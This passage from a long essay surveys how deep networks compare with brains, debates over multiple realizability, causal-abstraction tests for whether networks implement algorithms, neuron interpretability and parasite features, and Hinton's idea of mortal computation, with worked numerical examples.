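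Networks do very well on the neural half of this standard in some brain areas. According to Feather and colleagues, the best ones match a classic set of IT recordings about 90 per cent as well as the animals match each other, and they do nearly as well in the visual cortex of mice. They fall far short in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys following events that required them to predict what would happen next. The resemblance is therefore strongest in the sensory areas that researchers have studied most, and much less certain for the kinds of thinking that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about.

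The standard of comparison with other brains also helps with one objection about confounds. Malhotra and Bowers argued in 2024 that networks predict IT largely by responding to image backgrounds. Feather and colleagues replied that IT itself carries information about more than an object's category, so a good model of IT should too. The standard takes this extra information into account.

But predicting one person's brain responses as well as another person's brain does may still be too easy a test. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings of ten people who had watched about a thousand three-second videos. In almost every visual area, the best networks predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did. A network can do better partly because the other person's recording is itself noisy. The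 test became considerably harder when Höfling and colleagues used the average of all the other participants' recordings instead of one person's.

Höfling and colleagues then added a test that depends on the relations between areas. Activity in one person's V1, the first visual area of the cortex, matches another person's V1 well but matches later areas less closely. Suppose its scores for V1 and the next two areas are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A network layer that scores 0.9 for all three matches V1 as well as a brain does, but it is a poor model of V1 because it matches the later areas too closely. These profiles of scores across areas were very similar from one person to another. No network reproduced them as well as another person's brain did, and networks from the V-JEPA family, which had the highest overall scores on the ordinary comparison, did badly in most areas.

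*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that a single accuracy score can hide a network's failure to predict some of the variation that people's brains share. The study used brain recordings from eight people who looked at the same photographs. It separated their brain responses into the independent ways in which they reliably vary, then tested which of these could be predicted from a network and which from another person's brain.

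### What the networks leave out

Deep networks also differ from brains in ways that nobody needs an experiment to detect.

| | Brains | Typical deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Brief spikes whose timing varies | Continuous activations |
| Feedback | Many connections from later areas back to earlier ones | In most image networks, activity passes forward only |
| Cells | Many types of neuron, in a definite spatial layout | Largely interchangeable units |
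| Learning | Changes at synapses, by rules that are only partly known | Backpropagation, usually in a separate training phase |
| Data | One lifetime of moving, looking and listening | Up to billions of images, or far more text than a child hears |

The usual comparisons cannot show whether some of these differences matter. Yamins and colleagues used only each neuron's average spike count from 70 to 170 milliseconds after an image appeared, so the timing of individual spikes within that window did not affect the scores. Researchers who test only trained networks also do not compare how networks and brains learn.

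Adding biological detail has had mixed results. Feather and colleagues note that networks with spiking units often predict neurons and behaviour less well than ordinary ones. Feedback looks more promising. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* (2026) describes a network with feedback that learned to predict its next visual input. It resembled recordings from mouse visual cortex more closely than the alternatives did, and its feedback reproduced a known effect in which a neuron responds less when there is activity around its preferred part of the scene.

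In the study by Gokce and colleagues, CORnet-S, an image network with loops loosely modelled on those in the brain, scored well after very little training. Transformers, which have less built-in structure suited to images, began far behind but could overtake it with enough data. A brain-like architecture may therefore be most useful to learners with limited experience, such as animals. Slagter (2023) adds that what people already know and want guides what they look at as they learn to see, whereas most networks receive images passively.

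A defender of the network analogy can argue that a simplified model can leave out details, and that high scores show which ones are unimportant. This argument is reasonable for spikes if the aim is to explain what visual areas represent. It is less convincing for feedback and learning, because the analogy is supposed to explain how people acquire and use what they know.

### One mind in many materials

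Deep networks have also revived the debate about multiple realizability. Fodor had used multiple realizability to defend the independence of psychology, and many functionalists inferred that someone who studies the mind's program can ignore the brain. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that this inference combines two claims. The first, about what exists, is that a belief is not identical to any one type of brain state. The second, about method, is that psychologists can and should study the mind without studying brains or artificial networks. McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realizability supports the first claim but deny that it supports the second.

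They illustrate this with chess. People can play with plastic pieces, with coconuts on a beach or on a computer screen, so a pawn need not have a particular size or shape. Someone who knows the rules and wants to study strategy can ignore what the pieces are made of. But a spectator who does not know the rules might notice that the eight pieces in each front row look alike, and guess correctly that they all move in the same way. The shapes of the plastic pieces are useful evidence about the game, even though the game does not depend on them and a spectator on the beach might get no help from the coconuts.

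Psychologists are like the spectator, or like Block's engineer with the alien computer, because nobody has given them the rules of the mind. McGrath and Russin also suggest that people overlooked this because philosophers often imagined that psychologists already had a complete program and neuroscientists only had to find out how the brain runs it. In practice, psychological theories are usually vague about the details. A theory may propose, for example, that people combine the meanings of words, but not specify how they do it.

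This affects Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that a successful network might be a mere implementation of a symbol system. McGrath and Russin conclude that "not all implementation is 'mere'". If a language model turned out to implement rules of grammar, for example, researchers could ask which rules it uses, whether it needed any built-in help to learn them, and whether they match what linguists had proposed. The answers might lead linguists to revise their theory.

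William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale attacked multiple realizability from the opposite side in 1999. Their main argument, as McGrath and Russin reconstruct it, has three steps:

1. If mental states are multiply realized, neuroscience is irrelevant to psychology.
2. Neuroscience is not irrelevant, because studies of the brain have led to important discoveries about how vision works.
3. Therefore mental states are not multiply realized.

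Fodor and his opponents both accepted the first premise but drew opposite conclusions from it. In the chess example, the spectator learns about chess from the shapes of the pieces, even though chess can also be played with coconuts. If the example is sound, the premise is false and neither conclusion follows.

Bechtel and Mundale also argued, without relying on that premise, that philosophers had misunderstood what neuroscientists mean by a brain state. Neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what they do, and recognize the same area in different people and species despite many physical differences. Two creatures that share a mental state might therefore share a brain state too.

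This works fairly well for monkeys and people, but McGrath and Russin argue that deep networks show its limits. If a network on a chip did what the prefrontal cortex does, a defender of the identity theory could call part of the network a prefrontal cortex. But then "prefrontal cortex" would name a role that both neurons and silicon can play, which is the functionalist view.

McGrath and Russin say only that networks are the most plausible artificial examples so far of systems that realize human mental capacities. Whether any network does so depends on how precisely one describes the capacity. For example, brains and networks can both sort photographs into categories, but most current networks do not recognize objects by the features that people use.

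### What the convergence favours

Gokce and colleagues found that networks with quite different architectures reached similar brain scores after enough training. One explanation is that harder tasks can be done in fewer ways, which the philosopher Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle. There are many ways to tell a bear from a car, but far fewer to recognize a thousand kinds of object from any angle. Brains and networks that master the harder task might therefore arrive at similar solutions.

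Höfling and colleagues suggest a more modest explanation. Natural scenes have strong regularities, such as edges and repeated textures, and any system that adapts to them may come to represent them in similar ways. Brains and networks could share such representations but use them differently to recognize objects. Linsley and colleagues' finding that agreement with brains declined in the most accurate networks fits this explanation better than the contravariance principle, under which agreement should increase as networks improve.

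On either explanation, the similarity between brains and networks is abstract. The fitted formula can mix the units in any proportions, so a network can score highly even if none of its units behaves like a neuron. A high score shows only that the activations as a whole contain much of the information in the neurons' responses, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Because a brain and a computer can share this property, the results support functionalism, and with it the weaker reading of the software analogy, on which the mind is the brain's computational organization. They do not support the literal reading, because nothing in these studies suggests that brains store and execute instructions.

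The shared structure also does not look much like the contents of a traditional program. Yamins and colleagues included a hypothetical observer based only on the correct category of every object. It predicted IT better than chance but much less well than their network did, and it predicted almost none of the variation in V4. The match between networks and brains therefore depends on many graded distinctions that labels such as *bear* and *car* leave out, as Smolensky would have expected. But a list of labels is a crude substitute for a symbolic theory. A program that represented an object's parts and how they fit together might do much better, and Bowers and colleagues complain that researchers rarely test such alternatives.

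Some of the similarities between deep networks and brains may have come from brains, which makes the convergence less impressive than if the two had developed independently. Engineers took the idea of successive layers partly from the visual cortex, and they train language models on sentences that people produced.

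## Looking for algorithms inside trained networks, 1988 to 2026

A network's activations can predict a brain's responses without revealing the steps either one takes. To decide whether a trained network or a brain runs anything like a program, we need a standard for when a physical system carries out a particular algorithm. The standard should not be so strict that only digital computers meet it, or so loose that everything runs every program. Under a standard that loose, calling the mind the brain's software would be trivial, because a stone would run the same software.

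### A stone that sells drinks

Hilary Putnam, whose papers of the 1960s had launched the software analogy, later turned against it. In 1988 he argued that every ordinary physical object goes through the states of every machine table. For example, if the drinks machine described earlier receives a nickel every minute, it goes through the states S1, S2, S1 and S2. A stone warming in the sun also changes from minute to minute, going through physical states *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ in four successive minutes. If "S1" means "*p*₁ or *p*₃" and "S2" means "*p*₂ or *p*₄", then the stone goes through S1, S2, S1 and S2 too.

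John Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the steps of a word-processing program. If this triviality argument succeeds, it undermines functionalism, because a stone would have whatever organization functionalists think is enough for a mind.

One weakness is that the labels cover only what actually happened, whereas a system that implements an algorithm should also be disposed to follow it in situations that never arise. If nobody inserts a nickel while the drinks machine is in S2, the machine stays in S2. The stone keeps warming with or without a nickel, so by its labels it still moves to S1.

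In 1996 David Chalmers argued that a physical system implements a computation only if it has a separate part for each part of the computation's state, and these parts affect one another as the computation specifies. Putnam's argument treats each state of a machine as a single item, but the state of a real computer has many parts, such as the bits in its memory, and each step changes some of them depending on the values of others. A ten-bit memory, for instance, has 1,024 possible states, so a stone would need ten parts that could each take two values and that responded correctly to one another in all 1,024 cases. No stone does this by chance, and many philosophers assumed that a requirement of this kind had solved the problem.

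### Swapping values between inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turned Chalmers's idea into a definition that researchers can apply to artificial networks, where they can record and alter any activation. The definition treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by holding a variable at a chosen value.

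To show that a network implements an algorithm, one needs a way to translate the network's states into the algorithm's states, τ, and a way to translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, ω. The two have to satisfy this equation for every intervention *i* that they cover:

τ(result of running the network under *i*) = result of running the algorithm under ω(*i*)

Changing the network and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the change and then running the algorithm. If this equation holds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

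Their main example is a task that the psychologist David Premack described in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is "same" for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a circle followed by a smiling face and a frowning one. It is "different" for two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning one. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do this if given symbols to help, and some psychologists have argued that the task requires a mind that manipulates symbols.

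The obvious algorithm checks whether the first two objects match, whether the second two match, and whether those two answers agree.

A small network can do the same task with four inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄, each of which is 0 or 1. Each unit's activation is its total input, or 0 if that total is negative. The first hidden layer compares the objects within each pair:

*H*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)  *H*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

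*H*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄)  *H*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

The second hidden layer and the output unit, *Y*, compare the pairs:

*K*₁ = max(0, *H*₁ + *H*₂ − *H*₃ − *H*₄)  *K*₂ = max(0, *H*₃ + *H*₄ − *H*₁ − *H*₂)

*K*₃ = *H*₁ + *H*₂  *K*₄ = *H*₃ + *H*₄

*Y* = max(0, *K*₁ + *K*₂ − 0.99*K*₃ − 0.99*K*₄)

An output of 0 means "same", and anything above 0 means "different".

| Input | *H*₁ to *H*₄ | *K*₁ to *K*₄ | Output | Answer |
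|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | same |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | same |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, with *H*₃ and *H*₄ taken from 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |

For the input 1, 0, 1, 0, neither pair matches. The total at the output is −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which becomes 0. For 1, 0, 1, 1, only the second pair matches, and the total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

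Correct answers do not show that the network goes through the algorithm's intermediate steps. The last row of the table tests for those steps with a swap. The network first runs on 0, 0, 1, 1, which sets *H*₃ and *H*₄ to 0. It then runs on 1, 0, 1, 0 with *H*₃ and *H*₄ held at 0. In the algorithm, this amounts to leaving the first comparison at "no match" and changing the second to "match", so the answer should become "different". The network does answer "different", even though each of the two inputs produces "same" by itself.

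The variable for the second comparison corresponds to *H*₃ and *H*₄ as a group, so the two units have to be copied together. In the input 1, 0, 0, 1, the second pair also fails to match, but *H*₃ is 0 and *H*₄ is 1. Copying only *H*₃ from this input into a run on 1, 0, 1, 0 leaves both units at 0, and the network answers "different", although the algorithm predicts "same". Copying both units leaves the answer at "same".

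The network's match with the algorithm also depends on the range of inputs. If the inputs could be any numbers, the first pair might differ by 1 and the second by 0.001. Both pairs would be unequal, so the algorithm would answer "same", but the network would output about 0.008, which means "different".

Researchers could instead have checked whether they could use *H*₃ and *H*₄ to tell if the second pair matched. This would be much weaker evidence than a swap, which tests whether the rest of the network uses that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. Good enough instruments might make that possible, even though the pond does nothing with the word.

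### Rotating the activations

That network had hand-chosen weights. In 2023 Atticus Geiger and several colleagues showed that backpropagation can also produce networks that do the task, including with objects not in the training data, as long as the inputs have distributed codes. A year later they looked for the three-comparison algorithm inside such a network. They could not find groups of units that corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but they found the algorithm after they rotated the space of activations.

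A rotation can separate variables that every unit mixes together. Let *u* be +1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it does not, and let *v* be the same for the second pair. Suppose that training has produced two units with these activations:

*unit 1* = 0.6*u* + 0.8*v*  *unit 2* = −0.8*u* + 0.6*v*

If the first pair matches and the second does not, units 1 and 2 have activations of −0.2 and −1.4. If both pairs match, the activations are 1.4 and −0.2, so changing *v* alone changes both units. Copying only unit 1 from the second case into the first would give activations of 1.4 and −1.4, which correspond to *u* = 1.96 and *v* = 0.28. The network never produces either of these values without intervention, so the swap would test nothing.

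But one can recover *u* as 0.6 times unit 1 minus 0.8 times unit 2, and *v* as 0.8 times unit 1 plus 0.6 times unit 2. One can then change *v* without changing *u*, convert back to activations, and let the network continue. Geiger and colleagues include this step in their definition by allowing a reversible translation of the network's variables before grouping them.

Even if Ramsey, Stich and Garon were right that single hidden units represent nothing in particular, combinations of units may still represent something. Much research on language models now assumes that features are directions in activation space.

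### What a single neuron stands for

Superposition was for several years the leading explanation for why a feature lies along a direction instead of having a unit to itself. Researchers at Anthropic studied it in small networks in 2022. A network may need to represent far more features than it has neurons (the usual term for a language model's hidden units). It can do so by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

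Two neurons can represent three features in this way, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activations are 1 and 0. A later unit can read a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, and a threshold at zero removes the negative readings. If the first two features are present together, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and each of those two features gives a reading of only about 0.5. The method works best for features that rarely occur together, such as the Byzantine Empire and car brakes.

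If networks store features like this, single neurons should be hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and instead trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a related method.

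In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence. In one of the best-known examples, a circuit seemed to spread a feature for cars over neurons for dogs so that later units could recover it, but according to Cammarata no later unit does. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

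Cammarata also estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many of the rest have several jobs that are related by how they developed during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations.

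Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion by examining both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the author of the Gospel of John. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, which explains why it responds to two otherwise unrelated topics. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

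They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. This is evidence against the central inference in the 1990 argument for eliminativism, that storage spread over many units cannot have meaningful parts. They reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that adjusting selected neurons changes a model's behaviour about as well as using directions trained for that purpose.

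Even if most neurons are readable, there may be too many of them to follow. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that one language model lost only a little accuracy when they switched off all but the most active 8 per cent or so of the neurons they tested at each step. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In each family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many at each step as the smallest.

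These results are compatible. A programmer may understand every line of a million-line program and still not know how the program works. Even if the function of each neuron were clear, researchers would still need to look for groups of neurons. In the same-or-different network, *H*₃ has a clear function, which is to signal that *x*₃ is greater than *x*₄, but the algorithm has no variable for that.

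### Any network, any algorithm

If researchers can translate a network's variables before looking for an algorithm, they can find distributed algorithms, but Putnam's problem returns. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network implements every algorithm for the task it performs.

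The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, so no layer loses information about the input. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer can lead to any of the outputs, that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and that the network already gives the right answers.

The proof relies on the freedom to choose the translation. Because each input produces different activations, a complicated enough function can identify the input from them and work out what value each of the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the function can choose activations that make the network produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The comparisons take place in the translation, much as the labels supplied the computation attributed to Putnam's stone. But the stone's labels didn't account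 for what would have happened with different inputs, whereas these translations meet the requirement about interventions and parts.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily one can find such translations. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They trained flexible, non-linear maps to find this variable in the activations of small language models, and measured how often a swap produced the name the algorithm predicted. With the most flexible maps, the figure was close to 100 per cent, even in models that still had random weights and could not do the task.

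An untrained model doesn't contain an algorithm for working out who received a mango. The map had learned to read the order of the names from the activations and to shift the activations towards the right answer.

Two further results suggest how to detect this. The swaps mostly failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. Linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the activations, began to do well only as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found it natural to take this as support for linear maps, but said they could not justify the preference formally.

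### Should the translation be simple?

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. This restriction has some independent support, because each unit in a network begins by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use any information that a linear map can extract. A linear map could extract the two comparisons in the same-or-different task and many of the variables that researchers have since found in language models.

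But networks don't necessarily store everything this way. In 2024 Róbert Csordás, Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks encoded a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation pattern and its position in the pattern's size. Two occurrences of the same symbol lay along one line, the larger on top of the smaller, so no rotation could separate them. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would have missed this arrangement, which Csordás and colleagues compared to the layers of an onion.

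Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm for which a translation exists, because a researcher can use the translation to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that not every such claim is an explanation, since an explanation should help predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried.

They illustrate this with a circuit that does the same-or-different task in an unusual way. One part records whether the first pair matches, and another works out the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. No part records whether the second pair matches, but one can calculate that value because the second pair matches exactly when the two parts agree. A suitable translation therefore turns the circuit into the three-comparison algorithm, although most people would say that the circuit uses a different method.

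Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about generalization. Suppose a child who can do the task with shapes and faces meets a new version with shapes and arrows. If the child uses the three-comparison algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the new task should be easy, because comparing the two answers works as before. If the child instead learned to go straight from particular combinations of shapes and faces to the final answer, there is no reason to expect success. Finding that a system uses the algorithm therefore supports a prediction about the new task that the system's past answers alone do not support.

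This seems right, and it explains the problem with the untrained language models, where the map's success with familiar names did not extend to new ones. In a more encouraging case from 2025, Jing Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate a language model's intermediate variables. They could then predict whether the model would answer correctly on changed versions of a task, such as one that gave prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

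A network's training history can also support the claim that it has an algorithm. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers the way one adds hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorized its training examples and failed on other sums. Much later in training, it began to solve sums it had not been trained on. By then its weights converted each number into an angle and combined the angles with the rules of trigonometry. Nobody had programmed this method, which explains how the network could solve sums it had not memorized.

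### Parasite features

Researchers using linear maps can also find algorithms that are not there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a grammatical rule that no English speaker follows, in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. A language model with normal English grammar could be given an extra neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron would have no outgoing connections, so it would affect nothing.

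This neuron's activation is *g*. A second neuron, with activation *n*, does control the verb, which is singular if *n* is negative and plural if *n* is positive. Both sentences have singular subjects, so *n* is −1 in each. A researcher could also describe the same two neurons with the coordinates *p* = *g* and *q* = *n* − *g*, which is a valid linear translation.

| Sentence | *g* | *n* | *p* | *q* | Verb |
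|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | singular |
| The woman | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | singular |
| The man, with *p* from "the woman" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | plural |
| The woman, with *p* from "the man" | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 | singular |

Swapping *p* makes the verb depend on the gender of the subject in the other sentence, because *n* = *q* + *p* and changing *p* while holding *q* fixed also changes *n*. The translation joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a direction that controls the output, although the model never connects them. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They proved that linear maps can always produce one if the inputs form tight enough groups along one direction and another direction controls the output strongly enough. Rotations can too, under stricter conditions.

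Real language models represent gender without researchers adding neurons for it, even in sentences where the verb depends only on grammatical number. Sutter and colleagues found the absurd rule in the language model Pythia, using a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates.

Their second case is more worrying, because a sensible researcher might propose the algorithm. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. If a language model does the same, it should have a variable for the carried 1. Replacing that variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Using the map, they found a direction in Llama 3.1 that behaved this way for most sums.

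Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions found with the map. If the model needed them to carry the 1, its addition should have suffered, but its accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The model did not seem to need these dimensions, even though they were enough to control its answer. This is strong evidence but not proof, because language models sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may still represent the carried 1 in some other form.

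The parasitic cases also differed geometrically from a genuine feature. The direction that separated their inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. When the researchers ran the same search for the real rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions of activation space that produced the matching verbs.

Sutter and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders could also combine unrelated directions into one feature, which would cast doubt on the experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". But a false match is less likely there, because the researchers at Anthropic had not trained their features to support a particular hypothesis about Texas, whereas the maps in *Parasite Features* were trained on exactly the swaps they had to explain.

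### When a network contains a program

These results suggest four tests for whether a trained network contains a program, meaning an algorithm that explains how it gets its answers. Researchers should be able to find the algorithm's variables with a fairly simple map. Swapping the variables' values should have the predicted effects on inputs that weren't used in the search. Removing the variables should damage the network's performance, and the same search should fail in an untrained copy. The supposed variable for carrying a 1 fails the removal test, and the algorithm found in the untrained language models fails on inputs with new names. There is no sharp limit on how complicated a map may be, but the more it can compute by itself, the less its success reveals about the network.

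A network that meets these conditions still has no program in Piccinini's strict sense, but it fits the weaker reading of the software analogy, even if it represents the algorithm's variables in a distributed way.

Most matches between networks and algorithms are imperfect. Suppose that a network follows the three-comparison algorithm except for one pair of objects, which it treats as matching when they do not. One could say that it uses the algorithm and makes a mistake about that pair, or that it flawlessly carries out a slightly different algorithm with the exception built in. Geiger and colleagues note that the more exact description is not always the better explanation. There is good reason to call the exception a mistake if the network belongs to a larger system that treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it, or if the simpler algorithm predicts new cases better. Without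 such a reason, Smolensky's view that the rule is only an approximation seems more accurate.

Researchers have found algorithms for particular tasks, but nobody yet has a complete account of how a large language model works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how they work together. A complete account had proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to work that can improve safety within about 18 months, including research that describes models at different levels of abstraction. The difficulty may come from the tools or from the size of the models. A language model may also contain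 many small algorithms that each explain some of what it does, with no single program that explains the whole.

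## Whether a mind can be separated from its material, 1995 to 2026

When researchers find an algorithm in a trained network, they can copy the network to another computer and find the same algorithm there. The software analogy implies that someone could, in principle, copy a mind from a brain to other hardware in the same way. This is a stronger claim than multiple realizability, since an octopus and a person might both feel pain even if nothing either has learned could be moved to the other.

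### Knowledge that dies with its device

Artificial neural networks, like software, can be separated from the hardware they run on. An engineer can load the same file of weights onto thousands of chips, scrap the chips and load it onto new ones. In *The Mode of Computing*, Pineda (2019) describes such networks as virtual machines, which exist only as programs on ordinary digital computers. Pineda adds that their distributed storage is only simulated, because the computer keeps each weight at its own place in a conventional memory. Storing the weights this way also makes them easy to copy.

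In a 2022 paper, Geoffrey Hinton called computation "immortal" if what the system has learned can outlive any particular machine, and "mortal" if what a device learns works only in that device.

An analog chip can illustrate the difference. Suppose each connection on the chip has an adjustable setting, but manufacturing flaws make some components stronger or weaker than intended, so each connection's actual weight is its setting multiplied by a factor specific to its component. Two such chips, A and B, each contain one unit with inputs of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. As in the first example of a unit, the activation equals the total input if that is at least 0.5, and is otherwise zero.

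| | Chip A | Chip B with A's settings | Chip B after its own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 0.64, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.64, −0.5, 0.5 | 1.07, −0.33, 0.5 |
| Component factors | 1.25, 0.8, 1 | 0.75, 1.2, 1 | 0.75, 1.2, 1 |
| Actual weights | 0.8, −0.4, 0.5 | 0.48, −0.6, 0.5 | 0.8, −0.4, 0.5 |
| Total input | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.7 |
| Activation | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Training adjusted the settings to chip A's flaws without anyone measuring them. With the same settings, the unit on chip B produces no output, so chip B needs separate training.

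Engineers might accept this limitation to save energy. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) explains that immortality takes a lot of energy because a digital machine must keep correcting errors so that every 1 remains a 1. Seth also describes an extreme case from the 1990s, in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure programmable chips. Some configurations worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures.

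Brains perform mortal computation. No two people have the same wiring, so knowing the strength of a synapse in one person's brain would not help a surgeon operating on another's. Seth reaches the same conclusion by arguing that brains are too energy-efficient to be running immortal computations. That argument is weaker, because cells store a digital code in their DNA and repair it, so living things have enough energy for some error correction.

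But whether a computation is mortal depends partly on what one can measure. An engineer who knew all six component factors could transfer what A had learned to B by multiplying each of A's settings by A's factor for that connection and dividing by B's. This takes a minute for three connections, but nobody knows how to begin doing it for a brain, which has trillions of connections whose behaviour shifts with the surrounding chemistry. Mortal computation is therefore a strong reason to doubt that anyone will copy a human mind, but it does not show that copying one is impossible in principle.

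Hinton also suggested a slower way to pass on what a mortal device has learned, in which a second device learns to imitate the first one's outputs, much as a pupil learns from a teacher. The second device gains the ability without gaining the physical state that realizes it in the first.

### Is software a kind of soul?

Some critics think the idea of an immortal computation is a mistake. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that researchers who picture a software mind inside a hardware body have repeated Descartes' dualism in a form he calls "computational dualism". The interpreter that turns code into action takes the role of the pineal gland, where Descartes thought soul and body met. On Bennett's view, software is only a configuration of hardware, so all computations are mortal.

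Bennett's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by favouring the simplest programs that fit its experience. Researchers once thought that AIXI was the most intelligent agent possible. Later work showed that the truth of this claim depends on which universal Turing machine interprets the programs, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one machine. Bennett concludes that one cannot say how intelligent software is without specifying what runs it.

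A file of weights has the same limitation. If a computer reads the weights 0.8, −0.4 and 0.5 in reverse order, the total input to the unit falls from 0.7 to 0.46 and the unit does not fire. The file represents a working unit only for a machine that reads the weights in the right order.

This is a useful warning against treating a file as a mind, but the comparison with Descartes goes too far. Descartes thought that a soul could exist without any body. Functionalists say only that a mind does not need one particular body, and they agree that it always needs some physical system to realize it. A program that is "immortal" in Hinton's sense can move from one machine to another, but it also still needs a machine.

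Bennett's view does make mental causation simpler. If a program is a configuration of hardware, no one has to explain how it affects the hardware. This is close to Kim's solution, in which having a belief on a given occasion is just being in the state that realizes it. Both views have the drawback that two machines with different parts would share a program only in the sense that someone can describe them alike.

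### From hardware to algorithms

Minds may be able to move between machines in principle, but Piccinini (2025) argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that brains do not contain the kind of program that moves easily. He traces the contrary belief partly to a gap in Marr's three levels, which omit the architecture, a level between the algorithm and the hardware that consists of the computing parts and their organization. Marr and Tomaso Poggio had included a similar level in 1976, but Marr left it out of the 1982 book that made the scheme famous.

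The architecture of an ordinary computer consists of logic gates arranged into processors and memory. Engineers have built it from relays, vacuum tubes and integrated circuits, so it requires logic gates but not a particular material. Similarly, a general-purpose analog computer requires integrators, which add up a changing quantity over time, but these can be electronic amplifiers or balls rolling on a spinning disc.

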